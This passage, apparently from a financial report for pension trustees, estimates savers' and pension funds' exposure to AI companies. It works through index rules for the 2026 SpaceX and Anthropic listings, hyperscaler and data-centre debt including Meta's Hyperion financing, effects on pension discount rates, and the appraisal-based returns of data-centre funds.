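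Norway's sovereign fund keeps roughly 70% of its money in listed shares. Its managers closely follow a broad global benchmark chosen by the finance ministry, with somewhat less in North America than market values would imply. If AI companies make up 25% to 30% of its shareholdings, they are between 17.5% and 21% of the fund, or about $370 billion to $440 billion of its $2.1 trillion. This estimate is based on index weights, but the fund publishes its holdings by company, so adding them up would give a firmer figure. Norway's likely exposure is well above the Dutch average, mainly because Norway invests far more heavily in shares.

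### Savers in default funds

In an American 401(k), a worker who never chooses an investment usually ends up in a target date fund. The default funds of British workplace plans mostly work similarly, but their designs vary more, and some still hold a large amount of shares when the worker is 65 while others hold almost none.

The table assumes round figures for how much of each account is in shares, and assumes that AI companies make up 30% of those shares. It counts no AI exposure in the bonds. The last column shows the loss if AI companies' shares fall by 40% and all other prices stay the same.

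| Saver | In shares | AI exposure | Account | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US worker aged 30 | 90% | 27% | $20,000 | $2,160 |
| US worker aged 60 | 60% | 18% | $300,000 | $21,600 |
| UK worker aged 30 | 80% | 24% | £15,000 | £1,440 |
| UK worker aged 60 | 50% | 15% | £150,000 | £9,000 |

The younger worker has a higher percentage exposed, but the older one has far more money at stake. If the American aged 30 pays in $6,000 a year, the loss equals a little over four months of contributions. If the American aged 60 pays in $12,000 a year, the loss equals almost two years of contributions, and they have perhaps five or six years left before retirement. A saver of any age who moves everything from the default fund into an S&P 500 fund has an AI exposure of about 40%. UK savers whose default fund favours British shares have less exposure than the table shows, because few British companies build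 AI infrastructure.

### Why funds use cap-weighted indexes, and the objection

The case for cap-weighting is strong. It needs few trades, so an index fund can charge a few hundredths of 1% a year, while an active manager often charges half a per cent or more. It also doesn't require predicting which companies will do best. The economist William Sharpe pointed out that all investors together own the whole market and index funds own a proportional slice of it, so active managers as a group must own a proportional slice too. They therefore earn the market's return before costs and less after them. S&P's regular scorecards support this, showing that a large majority of active managers who invest in big American companies trail the index over long periods.

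Concentration makes the active manager's job even harder because many managers have limits on how much they can hold in one company, as an OMFIF article by Chris Carpentier of State Street Investment Management notes. A manager of emerging-market shares might be allowed to hold at most 10% in TSMC when its weight in the index is 14.4%. If TSMC rises by 50% while everything else stays flat, the index gains 7.2% and a manager holding the full 10% gains 5%. The limit leaves the manager 2.2 percentage points behind, whatever their opinion of TSMC. It also adds to tracking error, which measures how much a portfolio's returns vary from its benchmark's.

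Benham and Giordano argue against changing the index to reduce concentration. Equal-weighted and capped indexes spread money more evenly, but they require more trading, favour different kinds of company and hold less of the few firms that have produced most long-run gains. A company whose share price doubles adds 0.2% to a fund tracking an equal-weighted index of 500 companies, compared with 8% in the earlier example. The two advisers think trustees should judge concentration across the whole portfolio, since most boards have already decided how much risk to take in shares and hold other assets to soften a fall.

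Cap-weighting can turn an index into one large bet, and Carpentier argues that its returns depend increasingly on a single growth story. Cap-weighting spares trustees from forecasting individual companies, but with 30% of its share portfolio in one theme, the model fund relies heavily on the market's forecast for that theme. Counting that 30% as a single holding gives the portfolio an effective number of holdings of about 11 at most, so diversification offers little protection if the theme fails.

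Carpentier also questions whether other assets would limit the losses. By April 2026, the five-year correlations of both US Treasury bonds and corporate bonds with the S&P 500 were at their highest in decades. His employer sells the kinds of funds he recommends instead, but a board can check the correlations against market data. The five years included an inflation shock, so the correlations don't prove that bonds would fall with shares in an AI slump, when interest rates might drop. Still, a board shouldn't assume that bonds would limit its losses.

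The evidence on active managers supports using index funds to own shares, but it doesn't show how much of a pension fund should be in shares. If the model fund cut its shares from 45% to 40% of assets and kept the same index, its AI exposure through shares would fall from 13.5% to 12% of assets. The fund could do this without forecasting how any company will perform.

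## How newly listed AI companies enter index funds

In 2026, two very large AI companies held initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns the AI developer xAI, began trading on 12 June, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed on 19 November. Index providers' rules determine when passive funds buy shares in companies like these, and so when savers in those funds start to own part of Anthropic and how much of it they own.

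### What the rules control

Most indexes once made newly listed companies wait for months, so that investors could settle on a price before index funds had to buy. Fast entry is an exception that lets in very large companies after a few days of trading. The S&P 500 also requires companies to show a profit.

The other rules concern the free float. A company usually sells only a small fraction of its shares in an IPO. Founders, employees and earlier investors keep the rest, mostly under a lock-up, which is an agreement not to sell for a set period. Some providers exclude a company whose float is too small, since index funds might struggle to find enough shares. Most also apply a float adjustment, so a company worth $1 trillion with a 5% float counts as a $50 billion company. Its weight grows as lock-ups end, even if its share price doesn't change.

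### The providers' rules in December 2026

In April 2026, S&P Dow Jones Indices proposed shortening the S&P 500's 12-month wait to six months for very large companies and exempting them from the profit and float tests. It rejected all three changes on 4 June because it concluded that size alone did not justify an exception (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). However, it relaxed the float rule for its total market indexes, which aim to include nearly every listed American company.

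Nasdaq went the other way. Until the end of April, a company needed a float of at least 10% to join the Nasdaq-100, and then counted at its full listed value. Nasdaq (2026) has since dropped the minimum and uses whichever is smaller:

value used for the index weight = full listed value, or 3 × the value of the free float

This change made entry easier for companies with a float under 10%, but it lowered the weight of those with a float between 10% and 33%. Nasdaq gives the example of a $1 trillion company with a 6% float, which means $60 billion of its shares are in the float. The index counts the company at $180 billion, which was about 1% of the index in March. If funds with $600 billion track the index, they have to buy about $6 billion of the shares, or 10% of the float. With an ordinary float adjustment, they would buy about $2 billion.

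FTSE Russell introduced fast entry for its American indexes on 26 May (*Market Consultation*, 2026). It kept its 5% minimums for float and voting rights, but a company that falls short because of lock-ups can still enter if it will meet them within 12 months. In April, the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), whose indexes now belong to Morningstar, added a test based on the dollar value of a company's float. MSCI made no changes. Its fast-entry rules date from 2007, according to its *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026).

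| Index | Earliest entry for a very large listing | Float needed |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | After 12 months, with a profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four combined | 10% |
| S&P Total Market | After the 5th trading day | 10%, or a large enough float in dollars |
| Nasdaq-100 | After the 15th trading day, if among the 40 largest | None, but weight limited to 3 × float |
| MSCI global indexes | After the 10th trading day | Normally 15%; for large listings in the US, a float worth about $13 billion |
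| Russell US indexes | After the 5th trading day | 5%, or on course to reach it within 12 months |
| CRSP US Total Market | After the 5th trading day | 10%, or a float worth about $3.3 billion |

MSCI's dollar thresholds are from May and CRSP's are from December 2025, and both change with the market. At these levels, they hardly matter for a company the size of Anthropic.

### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

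SpaceX entered the CRSP index after the close on 18 June, its fifth trading day. Morningstar (2026) reports that it was then worth $2.4 trillion but had a float of only $109.2 billion, or 4.5%. It was the index's 106th-largest holding, with a weight of 0.15%. Investors track that index with more than $2 trillion, so they needed to buy about $3 billion of SpaceX shares, a little under 3% of the float. AdvisorAnalyst's *SpaceX and the Mega-IPO Problem* forecast that SpaceX would enter MSCI's indexes around 29 June and the Nasdaq-100 around 7 July.

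SpaceX was still outside the S&P 500 in November because it had not traded for 12 months, and it cannot join before June 2027. Its float and earnings are also obstacles. The float was below the 10% minimum in June, and Randewich reports a net loss of $4.94 billion for 2025.

Anthropic joined MSCI's main global indexes on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), which gives 21 December as the expected date for FTSE Russell's worldwide indexes. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) also gives 21 December for the Nasdaq-100. Under the fifteen-trading-day rule in the table, Anthropic would have joined that index on 11 December, but Nasdaq can move an addition that falls close to a scheduled review, and this one coincides with its annual reshuffle. MSCI added Anthropic a few days earlier than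 its ten-day rule implies, probably for a similar reason. Anthropic can't join the S&P 500 until November 2027 at the earliest.

Two savers with similar-looking American index funds can have different holdings. Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's initial weight would be zero in Vanguard's S&P 500 fund, 0.05% to 0.15% in its total market fund, and 0.65% to 1.30% in its extended market fund, which holds the American companies outside the S&P 500. Someone who owns both an S&P 500 fund and an extended market fund, as some workplace plans allow, gets Anthropic through the second. If Anthropic later joins the S&P 500, the extended market fund will have to sell all its Anthropic shares while S&P 500 funds buy.

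OpenAI had not listed by early December. *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell*, by Yoshimoto and McCarthy of FTSE Russell, names OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic among the listings that prompted FTSE Russell to consult on its rules. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh tentatively suggests that OpenAI will list in 2027. If it listed on Nasdaq that year, with a listing the size of Anthropic's, it could join most of these indexes within three or four weeks, but the S&P 500 no earlier than 2028.

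### A worked example

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. They closed about 17% higher on the first day, at roughly $97, so the float was worth about $95 billion. The Associated Press put the whole company at roughly $1.75 trillion, which makes the float 5.4% of it. Assume that index funds end up owning 20% of the float:

- At first they must hold 20% × $95 billion = $19 billion.
- If half the company later trades freely, the float is worth $875 billion at the same price, and they must hold 20% × $875 billion = $175 billion.

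Index funds would have to buy another $156 billion of shares even if neither the share price nor Anthropic's business changed. They would raise the money from new contributions and by selling a little of everything else they own.

The 20% is an assumption, but the Nasdaq-100 suggests it is plausible. Anthropic traded near $92 on 30 November, so its float was worth $90 billion and the index weighted it as if it were worth $270 billion. If $180 billion is still about 1% of the index, Anthropic's weight would be about 1.5%. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that over $800 billion tracks the index, so these funds would need about $12 billion of the shares, or 13% of the float. Funds that follow other indexes would add to that. The estimate in Inquisitr's title is half as large, but JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion,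 according to Parekh. JPMorgan's figure is closer to the estimate here, probably because of the three-times rule.

The $1.75 trillion figure is more doubtful. EconoTimes put Anthropic's first-day value at $1.27 trillion. MarketWatch's figures for 3 December, a price of $121.04 and a value of $1.58 trillion, imply about 13 billion shares, which would also be worth $1.27 trillion at the first-day price of $97. The larger total probably includes employee options and other shares that Anthropic has not yet issued. With 13 billion shares, half the company would be worth about $630 billion at the first-day price, and index funds would need about $126 billion of the stock, still more than six times their first purchase.

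Some of this growth could come soon. EconoTimes reports that up to 303 million restricted shares become eligible for sale on 15 December and up to another 303 million on 5 January. Together, they could increase the float by 62%, to about 12% of the company, which would be enough to pass the S&P 500's float test. Index providers may count the released shares as float even if holders don't sell them, so index funds could need more shares before many holders are selling. Nasdaq updates floats only at quarterly reviews, and S&P's committee can spread a large increase over several dates.

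The model fund's index holding in Anthropic would be modest. If its $4.5 billion of shares follow a global index in which Anthropic has a weight of 0.14%, near the top of Vanguard's estimate for its world fund, it owns about $6 million of the company. If Anthropic's float grew from $95 billion to $875 billion and other prices stayed the same, the holding would be about $57 million, or 0.6% of the fund's assets. Any stake the fund held through private funds before the listing would add to this.

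### The case for early entry and the case for waiting

An index is supposed to show what investors in a market can own. If it leaves out a $1.5 trillion company for a year, it is a less accurate benchmark, and an active manager who buys the company immediately is compared with a market that excludes it. Morningstar's *Big IPO Energy* (2026) adds that an index provider should have no opinion on price, and that choosing when to buy is a job for active managers. Early entry also lets a fund build its holding gradually as the float grows, whereas S&P 500 funds may have to buy a much larger position at once.

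Yoshimoto and McCarthy point out that the Russell indexes added some later winners more than a decade before competing indexes did. This is weak evidence for adding companies early, because Yoshimoto and McCarthy chose their examples knowing how well those companies had done. A fair comparison would cover every early addition, including those that failed.

The argument for waiting is that a new stock's price is least reliable in its first months of trading. The company has a short public record and few shares in circulation, and if traders know that index funds must buy on a given date, they can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price. The SEC's *Letter Type B*, a form letter that opponents sent to the American securities regulator, objects that Nasdaq's 15-day rule removes necessary price discovery. In the consultation summarised by Nasdaq (2026), asset managers mostly supported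 fast entry, while several individual investors opposed it in nearly identical letters. Nasdaq made a partial concession to its critics on float, reducing the proposed multiple from five to three.

Index providers also have commercial interests, and NEPC, an investment consultant, sees them competing for the money that follows high-profile listings. Nasdaq has a further interest because it runs an exchange, and MarketWatch notes that the prospect of joining the Nasdaq-100 has persuaded some companies to move their listings there. These interests don't make Nasdaq's early-entry rule wrong, and FTSE Russell and MSCI admit large companies sooner than Nasdaq does. But only Nasdaq weights companies with small floats at three times their float, which is harder to justify if an index is meant to reflect the shares investors can buy.

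### Returns after entry and after lock-ups

Research on IPOs gives some support for waiting. Jay Ritter's *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991) followed 1,526 American companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. Over the three years after their first day of trading, they returned an average of 34%, compared with 62% for similar companies that were already listed. Ritter later found that the shortfall came mainly from companies with small sales, so these results may have little bearing on Anthropic or SpaceX. Waiting a year would also avoid only part of a three-year shortfall.

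In *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups from 1988 to 1997. They found that share prices fell by about 1.5% relative to the market in the three days around expiry, and that trading volume rose permanently by about 40%. The price drop is a small loss for an index fund that already owns the shares. Most of those lock-ups released all the shares at once after 180 days, whereas Anthropic's shares are released in stages, which might soften the effect. But far more shares are locked up in Anthropic's case, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that billions of them could push down the price over the next year.

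The record under the 2026 rules is short and mixed. When CRSP's index added SpaceX, the company was worth about 37% more than the $1.75 trillion it had sought in its IPO, so index funds paid well above the offer price. Anthropic's shares instead fell from an opening price of $111.50 to a close below $83 by 25 November, the fifth trading day, when Vanguard expected its total market fund to buy. By 3 December they had risen at least 45%, to $121.04, a gain that savers with only an S&P 500 fund missed. Many of the restricted shares had yet to reach the market.

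## Measuring exposure through bonds and private credit

The model fund holds 25% of its assets in bonds and 5% in private credit, and both have put more money into data centres since 2025. A lender has less to gain from AI than a shareholder because it can earn at most the agreed interest. But it can lose money long before a borrower misses a payment. If investors start to doubt the borrower, they demand a wider credit spread (the extra yield over a government bond of the same maturity), which lowers the price of the borrower's existing bonds.

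### Why the hyperscalers began to borrow

Capex takes up nearly all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects their combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. A company can cover the shortfall by selling shares, as Meta did in October, but borrowing has advantages. Interest reduces taxable profit, existing shareholders keep their whole stake, and most of the hyperscalers had so little debt that lenders charged them low rates.

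Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, is not very worried about repayment. He says hyperscaler debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) have grown by $323 billion. That is a modest increase in debt by the usual standards of corporate lending. But EBITDA leaves out depreciation, a cost that a company can't avoid if it replaces its servers about every six years, so the comparison makes the borrowers look financially stronger than they are. Invesco's portfolios may also hold the bonds he describes.

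### What they issued

Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* gives Vanguard's count of bonds issued by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle:

| Year | Bonds issued | Share of US investment-grade supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 billion | 4% |
| 2021 | $41.7 billion | 4% |
| 2022 | $47.9 billion | 6% |
| 2023 | $17.2 billion | 2% |
| 2024 | $20.1 billion | 2% |
| 2025 | $93.3 billion | 6% |
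| 2026, to 31 July | $132 billion | 11% |

Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider fairly safe, from AAA down to BBB. By Brill's figures, companies had issued about $229 billion in 2026 by the end of November: $99 billion from Amazon, $80 billion from Alphabet and $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle. Microsoft had issued nothing. Nearly a third of the total was in currencies other than the dollar, so European and Asian bond funds are buying this debt too.

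Other counts are much larger. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's finding that debt tied to advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The Fed estimates that this debt makes up about 31% of this year's investment-grade issuance. The investment firm Apollo puts AI's share at nearly half, according to 赵.

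AI accounts for 11%, 31% or nearly 50% of new investment-grade bonds, depending on the source. Vanguard counts five companies, while the Fed uses a much broader category and excludes bonds issued by banks and other financial firms from its total. Apollo's definition is probably broader still. Even for the full year 2025, Vanguard's count of $93.3 billion for the five companies is well below the $121 billion that Bank of America found, according to 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (2026).

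### The weight in a bond index

A fund's exposure depends on the bonds it already holds, though new issues show where the market is heading. The usual benchmark for American bond portfolios is the Bloomberg Aggregate, which combines government bonds, mortgage bonds and investment-grade corporate bonds. Benham and MacLellan estimate that hyperscalers make up roughly 2% to 4% of it. Corporate bonds are about a quarter of the Aggregate, so a fund that holds only investment-grade corporate bonds might have 8% to 16% in hyperscalers.

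A bond index weights each borrower by the value of its outstanding debt, unlike a share index, which gives a company more weight when investors think it is worth more. A passive bond fund therefore lends the most to the largest borrowers, and the hyperscalers' share of the fund will keep growing as long as they sell bonds faster than other borrowers.

If the model fund's $2.5 billion of bonds follow the Aggregate, it has lent the hyperscalers $50 million to $100 million. To estimate a loss, a trustee needs the bonds' duration, which is roughly the percentage by which their price falls when their yield rises by one percentage point:

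loss ≈ amount held × duration × rise in yield

If the holding is $100 million and has a duration of 12, a one-percentage-point rise in credit spreads would reduce its value by about 12%, or $12 million, which is 0.12% of the fund's assets. A 40% fall in AI shares would cost the fund $540 million. Hyperscaler bonds would have to default, or become a far larger part of the index, to matter as much as the shares.

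Spreads on some of these bonds have already widened, while spreads on most other investment-grade bonds remain narrow. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, has seen AA and A bonds from hyperscaler-type companies trade at yields normal for BBB or even BB borrowers, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. Queen doubts that a company expecting a 30% return on AI will care about paying an extra half a percentage point, so he expects more supply and better prices for buyers who wait. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, thinks investors are reassessing whether the hyperscalers are good credits, and notes that the cost of insuring their debt against default has risen while the cost for banks has not. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank considers such worries overblown, given the companies' low debt and rising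 earnings. Heavy supply and doubts about credit quality would both widen spreads, so wider spreads alone don't show which is responsible, though the rise in default insurance costs for hyperscalers but not banks gives Slok some support.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Much AI debt never appears under a hyperscaler's name. The best-known example is Hyperion, a campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private investment firm, would own the campus. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Each side pays its share of about $27 billion in development costs, which cover the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, but not the servers. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash at the start, and Meta, which had already begun construction, received about $3 billion back.

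Blue Owl's side raised most of its money by selling bonds privately to large investors through Morgan Stanley. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025), which advised the bond manager PIMCO, puts the sale at $27.3 billion and says PIMCO's funds and accounts bought the majority. Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. It calls the borrower Beignet and treats it as the joint venture. In Clifford Chance's account, Blue Owl's funds borrowed the money and then invested it in the venture, which fits Meta's announcement better.

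Blue Owl's 80% share of the cost is $21.6 billion, so the bonds raised $5.7 billion more than it needs for construction. The extra probably pays interest until Meta starts paying rent, since interest on $27.3 billion at 6% a year comes to about $5.9 billion from October 2025 to June 2029.

Meta's lease starts in June 2029, according to the blogger findvalue23 in *Study*. Meta can renew it every four years, for a total of up to 20 years. Hyperscalers usually sign leases of at least ten years, Bisnow notes, so four is short. The short term lets Meta leave if it needs less computing power than it expects, and it keeps Meta's reported debt down because a tenant generally records a liability only for the years it is reasonably certain to stay.

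Few lenders would finance a building for 20 years on a four-year lease alone. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If it declines to renew or ends a lease, and certain conditions hold, it must make a capped payment to the joint venture based on what the campus is then worth. Meta decides whether to renew every four years, with the last decision after year 16, so the guarantee covers every point at which it can leave. Meta also bears construction costs beyond 105% of the budget, findvalue23 reports, so the venture covers about the first $1.35 billion of any overrun.

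Suppose Meta leaves when the borrower still owes $20 billion, selling the campus raises only $8 billion for the bondholders, and the guarantee covers the shortfall up to its cap. Blue Owl's investors would lose their whole stake in every case below, because lenders are repaid first.

| Case | Meta pays | Bondholders lose |
|---|---|---|
| The cap is $12 billion or more | $12 billion | nothing |
| The cap is $9 billion | $9 billion | $3 billion |
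| Meta can't pay | nothing | $12 billion |

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, puts the total of the caps on Meta's guarantees for other companies at $28 billion, slightly more than the Hyperion bonds. If nearly all of that covers Hyperion, the cap is unlikely to leave bondholders short. Their main risk is then that Meta fails to pay, since it owes both the rent and the guarantee. A slump severe enough to make Meta abandon Hyperion would also leave few other tenants for the campus, lowering its value and increasing the payment due under the guarantee.

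A pension fund should record Beignet bonds as a loan that depends on Meta. If the fund also owns Meta's shares, it could lose money on the shares even if Meta pays out on its guarantee, because shareholders bear the cost of the payment. Meta considers a payment "not probable" and has recorded no liability for the guarantee, so a trustee who reads only Meta's balance sheet would miss the guarantee.

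The Fed found that seven large technology companies had more than $3 trillion in commitments, including leases that have not started, purchase contracts and guarantees. That total is the face value of decades of future payments, so a trustee shouldn't add it to the companies' debt. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the figure from company filings and found that guarantees for others were only about 4% of it, or $115 billion. In August, however, Nvidia added a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio. Leases were $1.14 trillion. They matter to a pension fund because developers borrow against them, and the fund may hold that debt.

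### How the debt reaches savers

Bond funds are the most direct source of exposure. The Aggregate normally excludes privately sold bonds unless buyers have the right to have them registered for public trading, so a passive fund that tracks it may hold Meta's own bonds but none of Hyperion's. An actively managed fund can hold both, and Hyperion's bonds would appear in its list of holdings under the name Beignet.

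A saver in a default fund still lends little to hyperscalers. The 60-year-old American in the earlier example has $300,000, with 60% in shares. If the other $120,000 follows the Aggregate, between $2,400 and $4,800 of it is lent to hyperscalers, compared with $54,000 in AI companies' shares. A retiree who sells all their shares to buy corporate bonds for safety would lend hyperscalers far more.

Private credit reaches fewer savers directly, but it holds riskier loans. According to Universal Asset Owners' *The AI-debt cluster every passive owner is increasingly exposed to*, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the largest economies, estimated in May 2026 that AI-related data centres would need about $2.9 trillion of capex through 2028. Private credit might provide up to about $800 billion of that, or 28%. The $2.9 trillion may prove too low, since consensus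 forecasts reported by Chief Investment Officer put spending by the five hyperscalers alone at about $3 trillion from 2026 to 2028, although part of that is for things like warehouses.

The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier slices of data-centre debt. Business development companies are American funds that lend mainly to smaller firms, and savers can buy shares in many of them on a stock exchange. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, has warned that "it is hard to know where risk resides" in this kind of financing, and that this can make sell-offs worse.

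A pension fund can find out more than an outsider because it can question its managers. For each data-centre loan, it should ask who pays the rent, whether the lease ends before the loan does, who guarantees the building's value and whether construction is finished. A manager who can't answer has probably not assessed the risk. Brill reports that lenders increasingly want faster repayment, completed buildings and stronger lease terms, so loans made earlier in the boom may have weaker protection than new ones.

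The model fund has $500 million in private credit. LACERA's staff classed 5% to 17% of their fund's credit holdings as AI-related, and the same percentages would put $25 million to $85 million of the model fund's private credit in AI. Including hyperscaler bonds, the fund's total lending to AI would be about $75 million to $185 million, or 0.75% to 1.85% of its assets. The true figure is probably higher, because the bond estimate leaves out chipmakers, utilities and developers.

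Insurers expose annuity holders to AI infrastructure debt, though those people may think they have left the markets altogether. Someone who buys an annuity gives an insurer a lump sum in return for a fixed income, often for life. Companies also buy annuities in bulk to transfer their pension obligations to an insurer. The insurer invests the money mostly in bonds and loans, and must pay the agreed income even if those investments do badly. The insurer's own capital absorbs the first losses, so an annuity holder is safer than a bond fund investor as long as the insurer survives.

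Some private equity firms now own both life insurers and the private credit businesses that supply them with loans. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) calls these insurers dumping grounds for bad loans and argues that the public would pay for AI losses, because state guaranty funds cover policyholders when a life insurer fails. In most states, the funds cover an annuity only up to $250,000, so a retiree with a $400,000 annuity could have $150,000 at risk. Other insurers finance the funds through levies, which many states let them deduct from their taxes over time, so Dayen is partly right that taxpayers would pay. A worker whose company moves its pension plan to an insurer also loses the federal pension insurance that protected the plan.

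Berry (2026), in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*, also reports that life insurers have moved long-term obligations to offshore reinsurers and to their own subsidiaries. State regulators may struggle to judge whether enough good assets back these obligations. None of this shows that AI loans have weakened any particular insurer. A company choosing an insurer for its pension plan can ask how much data-centre debt the insurer holds, including debt held through its reinsurers.

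### AI debt and the value of pension promises

For company pension plans, AI borrowing can also change the reported cost of the pensions. The present value of a plan's promises depends on an assumed rate of return, called the discount rate. Accounting rules in the United States and many other countries call for the yield on high-quality corporate bonds, which in practice usually means bonds with an AA rating. When that yield rises, the reported liability falls, even though the plan owes every pensioner exactly the same amount:

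change in liabilities ≈ −duration × change in yield

The insurer MetLife found that companies with significant AI-related debt make up more than a third of the Bloomberg index of AA corporate bonds. Three of the index's ten largest issuers are hyperscalers, presumably Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, since Microsoft has a higher rating and Oracle a much lower one.

Suppose AI companies make up 35% of the AA group and their credit spreads widen by one percentage point, while other yields don't move. The average AA yield rises by 0.35 points. For a plan whose liabilities have a duration of 12, the reported liability falls by 12 × 0.35%, or 4.2%. If the same news cuts the plan's assets by 4%, its funded ratio barely changes. If rating agencies then downgrade the AI companies below AA, their bonds leave the group, the average yield drops back to its old level and the liability returns to its original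 size, but the assets don't recover.

| Stage | Assets | Liabilities | Funded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $950 million | $1,000 million | 95.0% |
| AI spreads widen and assets fall 4% | $912 million | $958 million | 95.2% |
| AI companies lose their AA ratings | $912 million | $1,000 million | 91.2% |

At the middle stage, the plan has lost $38 million but reports a slightly better funded ratio than before. At the last stage, the ratio falls by four percentage points because the list of bonds has changed, even though the plan's assets and pension promises are the same.

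The lower liability in the middle row is partly real, because a plan could buy the cheaper bonds and pay the same pensions with less money if the borrowers repaid. But the bonds fell in price because investors came to doubt repayment, so a board should not treat the improvement as secure.

Something similar happened in 2012 and 2013, when six large banks lost their AA ratings. Just before the June 2012 downgrades, JPMorgan Chase and BNP Paribas made up 22% of the AA index by value. MetLife reports that many plans' discount rates changed because the group of bonds used to set them had changed. It doesn't predict a repeat and considers a broad downgrade of AI companies less likely than a few selective downgrades.

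The 4.2% is a simplified estimate. Hyperscalers have sold many 20- and 30-year bonds, so the effect could be stronger for plans with many young members, whose pensions are due far in the future. Some plans also use only the higher-yielding AA bonds, which would give the AI companies more influence after their spreads widened. But the minimum contributions required of American companies depend on different rates, which the law smooths over many years. The effect therefore shows up mainly in the company's accounts, though a board that relies on those accounts could still take more investment risk or contribute less at the wrong time.

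A trustee can check months or years before any downgrade by asking the plan's actuary to recalculate the liability without the AI companies' bonds. In the middle row, that would give a liability of $1,000 million and a funded ratio of 91.2%.

US public plans instead generally discount their liabilities at the return they expect to earn on their investments, often close to 7%, so a wider spread on Meta's bonds leaves their reported liabilities unchanged. If the model fund's assets fell by 4%, to $9.6 billion, its liabilities would stay at $11.8 billion and its funded ratio would drop from 84.7% to 81.4%. Public plans often spread such losses over several years in the figures they use to set contributions, but the fall in market value would be visible immediately.

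## Measuring exposure through data-centre funds and direct stakes

A data centre's owners are paid after its lenders, so they earn more if the site does well and lose their money first if it does badly. The model fund can own data centres through its infrastructure and real estate holdings, which are 15% of its assets, and through private equity.

### How the money gets there

Most pension money reaches data centres through closed-end funds. These raise money through commitments and capital calls, and usually sell everything within ten or twelve years. An investor who wants to leave early must find a buyer for its share, often at a discount. Infrastructure, real estate and private equity managers all run closed-end funds that buy data centres.

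In a co-investment, an investor also puts money into a single deal alongside the manager, usually for a lower fee. Aware Super (2026), an Australian pension fund, put US$300 million into a business that indirectly owns Vantage's Asia-Pacific data centres. The deal came out of Aware Super's relationship with the manager DigitalBridge, with which it had already co-invested in the American operator Switch.

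Other funds own sites more directly. Telecompaper's *Yondr sells majority stake in Slough data centre campus* reports that GLIL Infrastructure, an investment company that British pension funds set up, bought the stake. Yondr, the developer, keeps a minority stake and runs the campus. Changes to American rules could bring private assets like these into more 401(k) plans.

For each route, a trustee needs to know the stake's current value and how much the pension fund still has to pay in. Suppose the model fund has committed $100 million to a data-centre fund, whose manager has called $60 million and now values the stake at $75 million. The model fund's exposure today is $75 million, but it could lose $115 million because it still owes $40 million.

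### How far the returns rest on appraisals

MSCI valued the data-centre holdings of closed-end funds at $122 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Infrastructure and real estate funds held 60% of that, and private equity strategies, including venture capital, held 36%. For 13.6% of the companies, the owners included funds from more than one asset class. A pension fund could therefore own the same company through both its infrastructure and private equity portfolios, and its reports would show two apparently separate investments.

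The returns look excellent over the full period:

| Annualised return | Mid-2011 to Q3 2025 | 2023 to Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre investments | 23.8% | 19.2% |
| Companies that operate the sites | 23.1% | 20.4% |
| Global private equity | 18.1% | 10.4% |
| Listed global shares | 10.1% | 21.2% |

At 23.8% a year, $100 would have grown to about $2,100 by 2025. Hardly anyone could have earned that, because closed-end funds pay money out when they sell an asset, and most of the capital arrived late in the period. Since 2023, an ordinary global index fund has done better than the data-centre investments. It also has daily prices and far lower fees.

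These returns also depend on managers' estimates of what unsold assets are worth. In 2023 and 2024, investors paid $26 billion into data-centre holdings and received $22 billion back, while the holdings appreciated by $29 billion. Because investors paid in $4 billion more than they received, their whole net gain depended on the closing valuations being right. If the $122 billion of holdings had sold for 20% below their stated value, investors would have received $24 billion less, wiping out most of the two years' appreciation.

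Sales give the valuations some support. Funds' investments in site operators that had already been sold returned 2.17 times the money put in, or 23.2% a year, before managers' fees, compared with 2.03 times, or 19.4% a year, for the other private investments in MSCI's data. But managers tend to sell their best assets first, and they sold these in a rising market. The annual rates also make the difference look larger than it was, since the operators earned only 14 cents more per dollar invested.

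A sale price is stronger evidence of an asset's value when the buyer is independent of the seller. EQT (2026), a Swedish investment manager, launched an AI infrastructure strategy and seeded it with EdgeConneX, a data-centre developer it had bought in 2020. A manager that moves a company from one of its own funds to another acts for both buyer and seller. New outside investors provide a check on the price if they examined it themselves.

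### Three sets of deals

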